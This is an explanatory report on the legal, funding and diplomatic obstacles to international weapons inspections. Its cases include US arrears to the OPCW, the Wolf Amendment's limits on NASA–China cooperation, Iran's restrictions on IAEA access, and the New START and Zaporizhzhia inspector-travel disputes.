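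The OPCW's director general, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operations, including deployments to Syria, would pause in December 2026. Since the fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, inspectors and the new Syrian authorities have found large quantities of undeclared chemical weapons there and are preparing to destroy them. Greg Koblentz, an expert on chemical and biological weapons, told Reuters that the shortage would also prevent new investigations into the use of chemical weapons in Ukraine and Sudan.

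It is unclear how much the United States owes the CTBTO. By October 2026, American policy was drawing criticism in Washington. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, noted that two leading nonproliferation agencies faced funding limits even though the State Department had said they directly advanced US national security.

### The smallpox laboratories

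The World Health Organization (WHO) allows only two laboratories to keep live smallpox virus, one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and one at the Vector institute in Koltsovo, Russia. WHO inspectors have normally visited each about every two years to check that the virus is stored and handled safely. The treaty that bans biological weapons has no inspectorate, so no other international body regularly checks these stocks.

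The United States formally left the WHO in January 2026. The WHO's lawyers say the country still owes its dues for 2024 and 2025, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *What happens if the UN goes bankrupt?* (2026).

The rules for the two laboratories come from resolutions of the WHO's members, and the United States is no longer a member. It could still invite the inspectors to Atlanta, but it would not have to. Russia is still bound by its membership, though it could refuse a visit to Koltsovo on the grounds that the American laboratory no longer had to accept one. The two governments are free to agree to continue the inspections, and a short agreement between the WHO and the United States would be enough to firmly commit the United States to inspections in Atlanta again.

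### Do the laws deter admissions?

Supporters of the membership laws say that organisations will hesitate to admit Palestine if they know they will lose their American funding. The Heritage Foundation's *What Palestinian Membership Means for UNESCO* argues that weakening the laws would encourage other agencies to follow UNESCO. Representatives Ileana Ros-Lehtinen and Brad Sherman called the funding bans "vital" to blocking Palestinian attempts to join.

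Palestine's record of joining UN agencies gives them some support. After UNESCO, Palestine joined UNIDO, the UN's specialised agency for industrial development, which the United States had left in 1996, according to *Palestinians join 2 UN agencies, chemical weapons pact*. UNIDO therefore had no American dues to lose. Palestine has stayed out of the IAEA, which had a great deal of American funding to lose.

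The threat of losing American funding did not stop UNESCO's members, who knew the law, from voting to admit Palestine. Palestine withdrew an application to the OPCW in January 2018 but joined five months later. Nobody has explained the withdrawal, so the threat may or may not have caused it. Palestine may also have avoided some agencies for other reasons, such as fear of losing its own American aid or of Israeli retaliation.

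The American withdrawals could provide a better test. If agencies that have lost their US funding admit Palestine while those that still receive it refuse, the supporters' argument will look much stronger.

### Does withholding money give leverage?

The membership laws give Congress little to bargain with once an organisation has admitted a member. UNESCO would have had to remove Palestine to recover its American dues, and the majority that had just admitted Palestine was unlikely to do that. The law did not allow partial payment, so the United States could not offer it in return for a smaller concession.

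Another part of the 1994 act is better suited to bargaining. It lets the President withhold 20% of US dues to the UN or a specialised agency that does not seek consensus on its budget, and pay the money later if that would serve American interests. The organisation knows what it has to change, and the President can reward the change by paying the withheld money.

The recent arrears are less clear. According to Prime, the State Department told the Washington Post that it continually assesses whether the OPCW can spend American taxpayers' money responsibly and wants the organisation to be as efficient as possible. The OPCW cannot tell from this which reform would release the money.

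The US administration demanded sweeping changes at the UN and then resumed some payments, including $725 million in September 2026 (Reuters, *US pays $725 million to UN*, 2026). The UN had already frozen hiring and cut spending. It is hard to tell whether these cuts were concessions, since an organisation running out of cash has to make them anyway. According to Amiri and Lee, some congressional Republicans thought the administration had not won enough to justify paying.

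Withholding dues also exposes a country to criticism and weakens its position when it insists that others accept inspections. Business Standard's *Iran slams US over unpaid OPCW dues* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Iran's foreign minister accused the United States of "crippling the world's chemical weapons watchdog". An IAEA member that is more than two years behind on its dues can also lose its voting rights, and with them some of its power to demand reforms.

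### Who can fill the gap?

Other governments can make voluntary contributions, but so far these have been small compared with the unpaid dues. Germany's and Spain's contributions to the OPCW equal about 13% of what the United States still owed in October.

Donors also earmarked the voluntary contributions for particular purposes, through trust funds for work such as the Syria missions and training. Earmarked money can work well for a single project with a clear cost, as it did when the European Union and Japan paid the IAEA to monitor Yongbyon, but it does not pay for the permanent staff on whom every project depends. The OPCW's December pause included deployments to Syria even though voluntary contributions partly funded them.

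A reserve is more flexible because the organisation can spend it on salaries or travel as needed. But the OPCW's €8 million would have covered only about five weeks of its normal budget, and members have to refill a reserve after each crisis.

A waiver can restore the full dues, but only where a law prevents payment. The waiver for UNESCO came 11 years after the cut-off. A waiver would not have helped the OPCW in 2026, because the government was already allowed to pay.

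Congress could add a standing exemption for the IAEA to the 1994 law before Palestine applies to join. Opponents of changing the law for UNESCO warned that one exemption would "invite additional exemptions down the road". Limiting the exemption to bodies that carry out weapons inspections would partly answer that concern, but would also remove the financial deterrent to Palestinian membership at those bodies.

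## What happens when officials may not cooperate with a particular state?

From 6 to 10 May 2011, John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, met Chinese officials in Washington to discuss trade rules, intellectual property and climate science. Three weeks earlier, Congress had barred his office from spending money on such meetings. Lawyers in the administration and at Congress's audit office reached opposite conclusions about the ban. Their disagreement bears on whether American officials could take part in inspections in China.

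### The 2011 condition

Holdren ran the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The ban, generally known as the Wolf Amendment, was section 1340 of the spending act of 15 April 2011. Its sponsor was Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funds OSTP and NASA.

The Justice Department's *Prohibition of Spending for Engagement of OSTP with China* (2011) quotes the restriction in full. NASA and OSTP could not use money from the act to "develop, design, plan, promulgate, implement, or execute" any bilateral policy, programme, order or contract to work with China or a Chinese-owned company. NASA also could not host official Chinese visitors at its facilities. Only a later law that specifically authorised an activity could exempt it from the ban.

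Because the ban covered planning, OSTP could not draft an inspection scheme with Beijing and then ask Congress for permission. But the ban applied only to OSTP and NASA. The State Department and the Department of Energy could still deal with China, so the amendment would mainly have hampered inspections that needed NASA's engineers, such as checks on rockets or satellites.

The ban put OSTP in an awkward position because a 1979 science agreement with China makes it the "executive agent" that coordinates the American side. A joint commission set up by the agreement manages work between the two countries' agencies on subjects including energy, health and nuclear safety. Holdren had signed a five-year extension of the agreement in January 2011, three months before Congress barred his office from working with China.

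### The Justice Department's defence

Holdren opened and closed the first of the May meetings, a dialogue on innovation policy with China's science minister. OSTP said one aim was to persuade China to drop procurement and patent rules that hurt American companies. OSTP then hosted a dinner for six Chinese guests and joined two days of broader economic talks. Nine OSTP employees worked on the events, according to Armstrong.

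OSTP asked the Justice Department which of its activities could continue. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, answered in an opinion dated 19 September. It reasoned that because the Constitution makes the President the country's representative to foreign governments, he alone decides when talks take place, what they cover and who attends. Holdren was the President's chosen representative, and his titles and scientific reputation could show China how important the subject was to the United States.

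The department accepted that Congress may decline to fund an office or attach conditions to its money, but argued that Congress could not use a condition to take over a power it had no right to control directly. The opinion cited a Supreme Court justice who had rejected the idea that Congress could weaken the President's pardon power by denying him money for pen and paper. It concluded that if OSTP had general funds for staff and travel, it could spend them on diplomacy with China. The same reasoning covered preparation, translation, meals and small gifts.

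To argue that Congress cannot choose the President's negotiators, the department relied heavily on executive branch sources, namely its own earlier opinions and presidents' statements objecting to other bills. The court decisions it cited recognised the President's leading role in foreign affairs in more general terms.

### Where diplomacy ends

The Justice Department accepted that part of the section was valid, because Congress could forbid activities that were not diplomatic, including much of the work of carrying out an agreement after negotiations ended. For example, Congress could refuse to pay for OSTP to take part in a conference at which American businesses discussed how to meet energy-efficiency targets that OSTP had agreed on with China.

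OSTP could, however, study how well an agreement was working in order to prepare for the next talks. It could also support a group of outside experts whose tasks included "on the ground" monitoring of whether each side kept its commitments, as long as the group's findings helped officials in discussions with China.

Verification could fall on either side of this line. If the President sends a NASA engineer to a Chinese launch site to check whether China has kept a promise, and plans to raise the result at a summit, there is a good argument that the visit is diplomacy. A permanent team that measures the same site every month under a signed agreement looks more like implementation, which Congress can refuse to fund. The team could argue that its measurements would also inform future talks, but the opinion does not explain how close the connection to those talks has to be.

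Another part of the opinion suggests a possible way around the ban. OSTP sits on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign takeovers for security risks and sometimes negotiates conditions with Chinese buyers. The department concluded that section 1340 did not apply to this work because the section covered only dealings that were both bilateral and in some sense cooperative. Lawyers could argue that an inspector, too, is monitoring China rather than cooperating with it. The argument is weaker for inspections because inspectors normally have to agree on dates, access and equipment with the government they are inspecting, and the amendment forbids coordinating with China "in any way".

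### Why no court settled the dispute

GAO took up the case at Wolf's request and published its opinion on 11 October. It found that section 1340 plainly covered the May events, so paying for them had also broken the Antideficiency Act. OSTP did not deny that the section covered them but relied on its constitutional argument. GAO declined to judge that argument, saying it would presume that a law passed by Congress and signed by the President was constitutional until a federal court ruled otherwise.

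In their opinions, GAO interpreted the section, while the Justice Department decided how far the section could bind the President.

Two days after GAO's opinion, Wolf asked the Attorney General to hold Holdren "to full account", SpaceNews reported. The Antideficiency Act provides criminal penalties for officials who knowingly break it, but the Justice Department, whose own lawyers had approved the meetings, would have had to bring the case.

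Nobody else was in a good position to sue. Individual members of Congress can seldom sue the government over its spending, and a private citizen would have had to show that a $3,500 round of meetings had harmed them. GAO's opinion did not bind the executive branch, and GAO knew of no court that had reviewed the provision.

Congress could still punish OSTP through its budget, and for 2012 it cut the office's funding by about a third. An agency that relied on the Justice Department's opinion to join an inspection would run the same risk. A later administration could also withdraw the opinion, which makes it a poor basis for inspections that must last many years.

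### The certification route

Congress has renewed the amendment every year since 2011. The act for 2012 added a form of waiver, under which NASA or OSTP can certify that a particular activity is safe. Later acts added a human-rights test and a role for the FBI, and lengthened the notice to Congress from 14 days to 30.

The current version is section 526 of the 2026 act, printed in the Congressional Record (2026). President Trump signed the act on 23 January, according to *NASA is funded. Now what?* (Kiraly and Koeppel, 2026). In mid-November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) still had only a draft of the 2027 bill. Congress had passed a stopgap in September, which would normally keep the 2026 conditions in force.

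| | Section 1340 (2011) | Section 526 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies covered | NASA and OSTP | NASA and OSTP |
| Ways around the ban | A later law | A later law, or certification by NASA or OSTP |
| Role of the FBI | None | Advises the agency and receives the certification |
| Notice to Congress | None | At least 30 days before a certified activity |

To use the waiver, the agency must certify that the activity poses "no risk" of giving China technology, data or other information that matters to national or economic security. It must also certify that its staff will not knowingly deal with officials the United States has found to be directly involved in human-rights violations. The certification has to describe the activity's purpose, agenda, main participants, place and time.

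The text gives neither the FBI nor Congress a veto, but an agency would hesitate to ignore an objection from the committees that write its budget.

An inspection would have trouble meeting these conditions. The 2008 waiver for Yongbyon let the President weigh risks against benefits, but section 526 requires the agency to certify that there is no risk. Inspectors reveal something about their own side whenever they unpack an instrument or ask a pointed question, so a cautious lawyer might refuse to sign. The notice period also rules out surprise visits. The section does not limit a certification to one trip, so an agency could perhaps certify a year of scheduled visits together, but it would have to give the places and dates in advance.

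Nobody seems to have published a count of the certifications. In February 2026 Senator Charles Grassley and Representative John Moolenaar asked the FBI how many requests it had received since 2015, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek NASA, FBI investigation into China-linked research*. They were looking into a 2024 paper that acknowledged NASA funding and whose authors were all from Stanford or Chinese institutions. The ban therefore matters to university researchers with NASA grants as well as to the agency's own staff.

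### Permission to study Chinese moon rocks

China's Chang'e-5 spacecraft brought back about 1.7 kilograms of lunar rock and soil in December 2020. China invited foreign scientists to apply for samples in 2023, but Americans with NASA grants risked breaking the Wolf Amendment by applying. At the end of November, NASA told them that it had certified the activity to Congress and that they had until 22 December to apply. NASA limited the permission to the Chang'e-5 samples and kept its other restrictions on work with China.

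In April 2025 China chose seven foreign institutions to receive samples, including two American universities with NASA funding, Brown and Stony Brook. The certification route worked, although scientists had spent much of the application period unsure whether they could apply.

The samples were also an easy case, because they were coming from China to the United States and studying them did not require sending sensitive American technology to China. An inspector at a Chinese rocket factory would have to bring measuring equipment and discuss the results with Chinese engineers, so NASA would find it much harder to certify that nothing useful could leak.

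### Meetings of many countries

The amendment restricts bilateral work, so NASA can attend meetings with Chinese scientists when other countries also take part. NASA staff have not always read it that way. In 2013 NASA's Ames Research Center in California turned away Chinese applicants to a conference on the Kepler space telescope, and several American astronomers announced a boycott. NASA had recently tightened its rules on foreign visitors because of security concerns, which added to the confusion.

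Wolf wrote to NASA that his amendment covered bilateral work and official Chinese visitors, and did not stop individual Chinese scientists from attending a conference open to many countries. NASA then let the scientists apply.

Staff at Ames risked more by admitting a forbidden visitor than by excluding a permitted one. Officials planning an inspection would have the same incentive to err on the side of exclusion, so an exemption would need wording that a visitor office can apply without legal advice. Wolf's reading also suggests that NASA could lend an expert to an international inspectorate that included China. The ban could apply again if NASA then negotiated the details of a visit with Beijing alone.

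### The espionage that Congress fears

Wolf and other supporters of the ban worried that China would use scientific cooperation to acquire military technology. They could point to the Cox Report, released in May 1999 by a House committee on Chinese acquisition of American technology, which was led by Christopher Cox, a California Republican. The report concluded that China had stolen design information on seven American nuclear warheads, and that two American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets while investigating failed launches.

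In their own assessment that year, American intelligence agencies agreed that China had obtained secret weapons information by spying and that this had probably speeded up its programme. But China had also learned from published research, contacts with foreign scientists and its own work, and the agencies could not tell how much each had contributed. Scholars at Stanford argued that several of the Cox Report's claims were exaggerated or poorly supported.

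The Cox Report helped to end a programme that had improved nuclear security. From the mid-1990s, scientists from the American weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia worked with Chinese counterparts on guarding and accounting for nuclear material, and discussed ways to verify arms-control agreements. In 1998 the two sides demonstrated locks, sensors and measuring equipment together in Beijing. The exchanges stopped the next year. The report was not the only cause, since relations were already poor and American aircraft had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999.

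The two governments later resumed work on civilian nuclear security and opened a training centre in Beijing in 2016, but the exchanges between the weapons laboratories do not seem to have recovered. American specialists thus lost regular contact with the people who knew most about the security of China's military nuclear material and who would have to help design any inspection of it.

Supporters of the cut-off could reply that contact with scientists was one way China had learned about American weapons. A specialist who knows enough to design a check on warheads usually also knows secrets about them. Sending someone without that knowledge would protect the secrets but make the inspection less useful.

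### Visitors to American weapons laboratories

A Senate bill of April 1999 would also have closed the three weapons laboratories to citizens of countries on the Department of Energy's sensitive list, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP 1999). A 1998 Los Alamos document shows that the list included India, Israel and Taiwan as well as China and Russia. The bill would have let the Secretary of Energy make exceptions for individuals if he gave Congress ten days' notice.

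A ban on visits to U.S. nuclear laboratories took effect that November and lasted until 12 October 2000, according to the Arms Control Association's *Foreign Visits to U.S. Nuclear Labs to Resume* (2000). The law also prohibited contact with laboratory scientists and use of the laboratories' computers, even unclassified ones. A Chinese specialist therefore could not replace a cancelled visit by working with the same scientists remotely.

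Congress returned to the idea in 2024 with a proposed ban on Chinese and Russian visitors to nuclear sites. ExchangeMonitor's *White House says proposed NDAA restriction on nuclear site visitors* (2024) reports that the Biden administration objected on 11 June. The administration said the laboratories already screened visitors, and it warned, as quoted by AIP, that a ban would "severely limit our ability to engage with Chinese and Russian experts" on preventing the spread of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

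Congress passed a ban anyway, but the final text partly met this objection. Ambrose (2024) describes its terms in *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries*. From 15 April 2025, citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea may not enter the non-public areas of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. The ban exempts people who are also US citizens or permanent residents, and people involved in certain work to counter weapons proliferation or terrorism. The Secretary of Energy can grant waivers in other cases.

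This law contains both a standing exemption and a waiver. How well the exemption works depends on what the laboratories count as nonproliferation work. A Chinese expert who comes to discuss the security of nuclear material has a good case for the exemption, but one who wants to examine an American radiation detector, because her government will not otherwise trust its readings, may have a harder time qualifying.

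An order from the Department of Energy calls the prohibition "absolute", which is hard to reconcile with these exceptions. The department may use the word only to distinguish the four countries' citizens from other visitors, whom it assesses for counterintelligence risk. But staff who read it literally could turn away someone the law allows in, much as NASA's staff did in 2013.

Some buildings are used for both weapons work and basic research. Congress's explanation of the law allows the department to apply the ban to only parts of these buildings, including the National Ignition Facility at Livermore. The department could then keep a room available for joint research without opening the weapons areas around it.

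Other restrictions apply beyond the three laboratories. Taiwan's *Liberty Times* reports that the 2026 spending act bars Chinese and Russian citizens from plants that produce nuclear weapons. A U.S. House bill, the *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025*, proposed barring citizens of China, Russia and other listed countries from the National Laboratories generally, most of which do not design weapons.

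The current ban came from an annual defence act, so the next act could change it. The House passed its defence bill for 2027 on 22 July 2026 by 219 votes to 206, but the Senate had failed to open debate on its own version, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. MeriTalk's list of the House bill's technology provisions includes a programme for reporting AI failures and vulnerabilities within the Defense Department, but no new limit on foreign cooperation.

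A bill to set NASA's policies would go further. Jalopnik's *Senate Lays Out Its Biggest Plans For NASA In Years* reports that a Senate committee approved the bill in 2026, and that it would bar NASA from working with China and from receiving Chinese officials at its centres. If Congress moved the ban into a policy act without an expiry date, opponents would have to pass a new law to remove it.

### Research without AI

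The 1979 science agreement between the United States and China lapsed in August 2024 after two short extensions. The two countries renewed it that December for five years but narrowed it to basic research. The State Department said it would not cover critical and emerging technologies such as AI.

Because of this omission, a joint project on checking AI systems cannot use the agreement's existing procedures. Under the 1979 text, agencies could sign further accords that settled funding and intellectual property, and the joint commission could resolve problems. Officials working on AI would have to negotiate such arrangements themselves, and those at OSTP would also have to consider the Wolf Amendment. The omission does not forbid American officials to discuss AI with China, and the two governments have a separate AI dialogue.

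American universities also face tighter limits. The National Science Foundation, a major funder of academic research, used to approve work with restricted institutions case by case, but in July 2026 it moved to ban such work. *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that the ban also covers those institutions' employees. An American researcher with a foundation grant could lose a Chinese partner because of the partner's employer, even if their project was harmless.

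The White House budget office has proposed a broader rule. *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), in which the Chinese state newspaper Global Times summarizes a Washington Post report, describes the rule as extending the Wolf Amendment to all federal agencies and to scientists with federal funding. The proposal drew nearly half a million public comments, and about 88% of the 50,000 that the Post examined were negative.

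The budget office published the proposal on 29 May, and Congress has blocked it from finalising the rule until at least 11 December, according to Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026). The rule would amend the regulations for federal grants and similar awards, so it would most likely affect universities rather than government inspectors. But inspectors may depend on methods that universities develop. If American and Chinese researchers cannot test a method together, each government may have to trust the other's claim that it works, or spend time repeating the tests at home.

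## Who is allowed to inspect, and can they get there?

An inspector whose own government lets her work abroad still needs the consent of the state she will inspect. Few governments would let a foreign organisation send anyone it liked into a nuclear plant or a missile base, so inspection agreements usually let the state refuse particular people. The agreements also try to stop states from using that right to block all inspections.

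### How a state accepts or refuses an inspector

A state has 30 days to accept or refuse an inspector proposed by the IAEA, but it could keep the inspector out by never replying. East Germany's agreement, published in the country's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972), let the director general designate only officials whom the government had accepted. The Additional Protocol closes this gap by treating an inspector as designated unless the state objects within three months.

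Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW sends each member state a list of its inspectors' names, nationalities and ranks. Everyone on the list can inspect that state unless it rejects them in writing. A state can later object to an inspector it has accepted, but once it has received notice of an inspection, it can't remove anyone from that team.

| | IAEA model agreement | Chemical Weapons Convention |
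|---|---|---|
| Time to object | 30 days | 30 days |
| If the state does not reply | No designation | The inspector is accepted |
| Later objections | At any time | At any time, but not for an inspection already announced |
| Repeated refusals | Director general can go to the Board of Governors | Director general can go to the Executive Council |
| Visas | "As quickly as possible" | Within 30 days, valid for at least two years |

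If one country owns a chemical facility on another's territory, both must accept the inspectors, according to the convention's inspection rules on the Federation of American Scientists website.

Neither the IAEA's board nor the OPCW's council can force a state to admit an inspector. They can criticise the state or report it to the UN Security Council, but first they have to agree that its refusals are obstructing inspections. Obstruction is hard to show if the state rejects one person at a time and accepts most of the replacements. Under the IAEA's 1961 general rules on inspectors, the director general "may" refer repeated refusals to the board, so he also has to decide whether a confrontation is worthwhile.

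Visas and immunities protect inspectors after the state has accepted them. Under the chemical weapons treaty, inspectors have much the same immunities as diplomats, and the state may not search their papers or samples. The treaty also protects them while they travel through other member states. IAEA inspectors have immunity for what they say and do in their work.

Even with these protections, inspectors cannot go wherever they like. India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, the office that receives OPCW teams, helps them through customs and arranges their transport. Its staff also escort the inspectors and make sure they stay strictly within their mandate.

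Immunity also depends on how local officials behave. In October 2019, guards at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant stopped an IAEA inspector because, Iran said, a detector had found traces of explosives on her, and Iran withdrew her accreditation. The agency said Iran had temporarily prevented an inspector from leaving the country, and called this unacceptable.

### Nationality in Iran

In its 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers, Iran agreed to let the IAEA designate 130 to 150 inspectors for the country and to "generally" accept inspectors from countries with which it had diplomatic relations. The United States and Iran had had no relations since 1980, so the deal left out Americans, although the United States had helped negotiate it and was the IAEA's largest contributor.

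In September 2023 Iran withdrew the designation of several inspectors. Diplomats told reporters that there were eight, all French or German. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said that Iran had removed about a third of the agency's core group of experienced inspectors for the country, including some with unique knowledge of enrichment.

Grossi acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally allowed Iran to do this, but said it seriously affected the agency's work. He asked Iran to reconsider, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Nasser Kanaani, confirmed the decision and complained that the United States and three European countries had "abused" the IAEA's board for political purposes. He criticized the inspectors' governments but did not accuse the inspectors themselves of anything.

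Losing eight inspectors matters, even though the deal allowed for at least 130, because few inspectors know enrichment plants well. Only about a dozen countries enrich uranium, including France, Germany and the United States. By excluding all three nationalities, Iran ruled out many of the people most likely to have worked with centrifuges. The agency could train others, but a new inspector would not know how a particular hall had looked five years earlier, or which pipes had moved.

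The agreement's remedy did not bring the inspectors back. In June 2024 the IAEA's board called on Iran to reverse its decision. That November Iran agreed to consider accepting four other experienced inspectors. The law did matter in this case, because it let Iran punish European governments without openly breaking its agreement. A rule like the OPCW's, which protects a team once the state has notice of an inspection, would not have helped much, since Iran could have removed the inspectors between visits.

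### Iran's law of July 2025

In the summer of 2025, Iran made every IAEA visit subject to approval by its Supreme National Security Council, a group of senior political and military officials. On 25 June, a day after a ceasefire ended 12 days of Israeli and American air strikes, parliament passed the law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The suspension lasts until Iran is satisfied that its nuclear sites and scientists are safe and that other countries respect its right to enrich uranium.

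Iran's safeguards agreement has been in force since 15 May 1974, according to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974). Under general treaty law, a state cannot use its own laws to justify breaking an agreement. Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

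Some inspections still took place under the law. In November 2025 the IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors were back in Iran and had visited many of the facilities that the strikes had not hit, so the council must have been willing to approve some visits and not others. The law's main effect was to make refusal the default. Officials who want to allow a visit now have to persuade the council, whereas previously officials who wanted to refuse one had to justify it under the agreement.

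A new war began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reports that, in the quarter before November, the IAEA's only inspections in Iran were at the undamaged Bushehr nuclear power plant. Inspectors had not entered the bombed enrichment sites since June 2025.

The uranium that the agency cannot verify includes an estimated 440.9 kilograms that Iran had enriched to as much as 60% by 13 June 2025, when the strikes began. If enriched further, this could be enough for up to ten nuclear weapons, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) notes that the figure is not an estimate of the current stock, and that being unable to check the uranium does not prove that Iran has diverted it.

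Inspectors have also never seen a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the attacks prevented them. The law did not cause that first missed visit, because parliament had not yet passed it. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

### Is the law the reason for the refusal?

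On 15 November 2026 Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said Iran would not open the damaged sites until it had what it wanted and the war was over for good. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that he suspected the agency wanted to inspect them to find out how well American weapons had worked.

Iran developed this argument in a statement to the agency's members three days later. The United States sits on the IAEA's board and would learn what inspectors found. Iran said nobody could guarantee that the United States would not use the information to plan further attacks. It also pointed out that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV, reported in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) that Reza Najafi, Iran's envoy to the agency, said blaming Iran for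 the missing inspections reversed cause and effect.

The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". They said that Grossi had repeatedly found no technical reason to keep inspectors out, and that his staff had long been ready to return.

Iran's fear that an inspection would help an attacker is plausible, because it would show which equipment survived and where the uranium is now. But the fear does not explain why Iran has told the agency so little in writing. The Jerusalem Post reports that Iran has not said what happened to the enriched uranium. A written report would reveal less than a visit, and the agency could treat some of it as confidential. Grossi has proposed resuming inspections in steps, which would let Iran begin with the least sensitive information.

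Repealing the law would probably not reopen the bombed sites. Gharibabadi based his refusal on the war and Iran's demands, and the government could keep inspectors out without a statute. The law gives the refusal a formal procedure and makes it harder for a future foreign minister to offer access quickly. Iran's foreign ministry denies any breach, and its spokesman said on 9 November that Iran had not stopped fulfilling its obligations to the agency.

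### Flights, visas and New START

In 2022, Russia complained that foreign sanctions were keeping its inspectors from travelling to the United States for inspections under New START. This 2010 treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year at the other's missile, submarine and bomber bases. The two countries had paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic.

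Russia invaded Ukraine before the inspections resumed. The United States, Canada and European countries then closed their airspace to Russian aircraft, and direct flights between Russia and the United States ended. New START required inspectors to give only 32 hours' notice before they arrived, which made surprise possible but left little time to arrange an unusual route.

The United States wanted to resume inspections in August 2022, but on 8 August Russia announced that it was temporarily withdrawing its sites from inspection under a clause for exceptional cases in the treaty's protocol. Its foreign ministry said that Russian inspectors could not travel to the United States on equal terms because of closed airspace, the lack of normal flights, and trouble obtaining visas, including transit visas from American allies. The ministry said that American inspectors faced no similar obstacles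 travelling to Russia, so resuming inspections would give the United States a one-sided advantage. Russia promised to readmit inspectors once the two sides had solved these problems.

The State Department said that American sanctions were compatible with the treaty and did not prevent Russian inspectors from coming. In January 2023 it reported to Congress that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections and failing to attend a meeting of the commission that handled disputes.

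Russia was right that its inspectors could no longer travel as they had before the war. The American reply may also have been accurate about American rules, but those rules covered only part of the journey. Washington could issue visas and clear a Russian plane to land, but it could not order Germany or Canada to let the plane through, because New START bound only the United States and Russia. The chemical weapons treaty handles this problem better, since it requires every member to protect inspectors in transit and nearly every country has joined. The airspace bans did have exceptions. The European Union's, for example, let national authorities approve individual flights for humanitarian and some other purposes.

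Russia could have tested the American assurance by announcing an inspection and sending a team. If an American ally had then refused the team passage, Russia would have had strong evidence for its complaint. It does not appear to have tried this. It also gave up an obvious chance to negotiate a solution by postponing the treaty commission's meeting on restarting inspections shortly before it was due to begin in Cairo at the end of November 2022.

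In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. His main reasons were American support for Ukraine, Ukrainian attacks on Russian bomber bases, and the nuclear weapons of Britain and France, which the treaty did not limit. Easier travel would have addressed none of these. The sanctions had made inspections harder to arrange, but by this point they look more like a pretext for Russia's refusal than its cause.

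In June 2023 the United States created the obstacle it had denied existed. It revoked the visas of Russian New START inspectors and aircrew as a countermeasure, and said it would reverse this if Russia returned to compliance. From then on, a Russian team could not have entered the United States even if Moscow had wanted to send one.

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. Neither country had inspected the other's bases under it for nearly six years. The parties to a future treaty could reduce the travel problem by exempting inspectors' flights from sanctions and getting several transit countries to agree to the exemption in advance. That would have removed Russia's first argument in 2022, but Russia would probably still have been reluctant to allow inspections.

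### Whose border does an inspector cross at Zaporizhzhia?

Ukraine and Russia both say they want IAEA staff at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. Russian forces have held the plant since March 2022, and the agency has kept a small team there since that September, mainly to monitor safety. The teams originally travelled from Ukrainian-held territory and crossed the front line a few kilometres from the plant. Each team normally stayed about a month.

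In December 2024 a drone badly damaged an IAEA vehicle during a change of teams, according to the IAEA's *Update 279*. The agency tried to change teams again in February, after both sides had promised in writing that the journey could go ahead safely. The IAEA's *Update 274* (2025) reports that the agency cancelled the journey because fighting made it too dangerous. The team at the plant ended up staying for more than 80 days.

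The IAEA team at the Zaporizhia nuclear plant left on 1 March 2025 after a delay. The agency changed the route and brought the replacements through Russia and Russian-held territory, so nobody had to cross the front line. The plant's Russian management called this "of fundamental importance", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA staff rotation complete at Zaporizhia following delay*.

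The route to the plant determines whose permission IAEA staff need. They enter from Ukraine with Ukraine's permission, but entering from Russia requires permission from Russia, which claims that the plant is on its soil. The UN General Assembly declared Russia's annexation of the region invalid in October 2022, and the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025) confirms that the agency complies with that resolution. If its staff regularly arrived through Russia, Moscow could still cite those trips as evidence that it governs the area.

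Ukraine protested before the agency's next board meeting. According to the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine's *Rotation of IAEA Experts at ZNPP Should Take Place* (2025), the country's energy minister told Grossi that staff must travel "exclusively via routes agreed upon with the Ukrainian authorities", through territory that Ukraine fully controls. The minister said using the route had broken both Ukrainian and international law, and complained that Ukraine no longer knew for certain who was at the plant on the agency's behalf.

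Ukraine's foreign ministry said it had offered a safe and legal route, but Russia had refused to guarantee the team's safety unless the team left through occupied territory. The ministry called the journey a humanitarian evacuation rather than a change of staff, according to Babel's *The IAEA observers rotated at the Zaporizhzhia NPP*. This let Ukraine accept the agency's rescue of its staff without accepting the route as a precedent.

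Grossi called the route an exception and denied that it had any political meaning. "I could not take risks with the lives of my experts," he said, as quoted in World Nuclear News' *Grossi*. He also said that he had discussed it with President Volodymyr Zelensky and had not acted unilaterally, according to Ukrinform's *IAEA rotatation at ZNPP done via Russian-controlled territory for security reasons*. In that answer, he did not say whether Zelensky had agreed.

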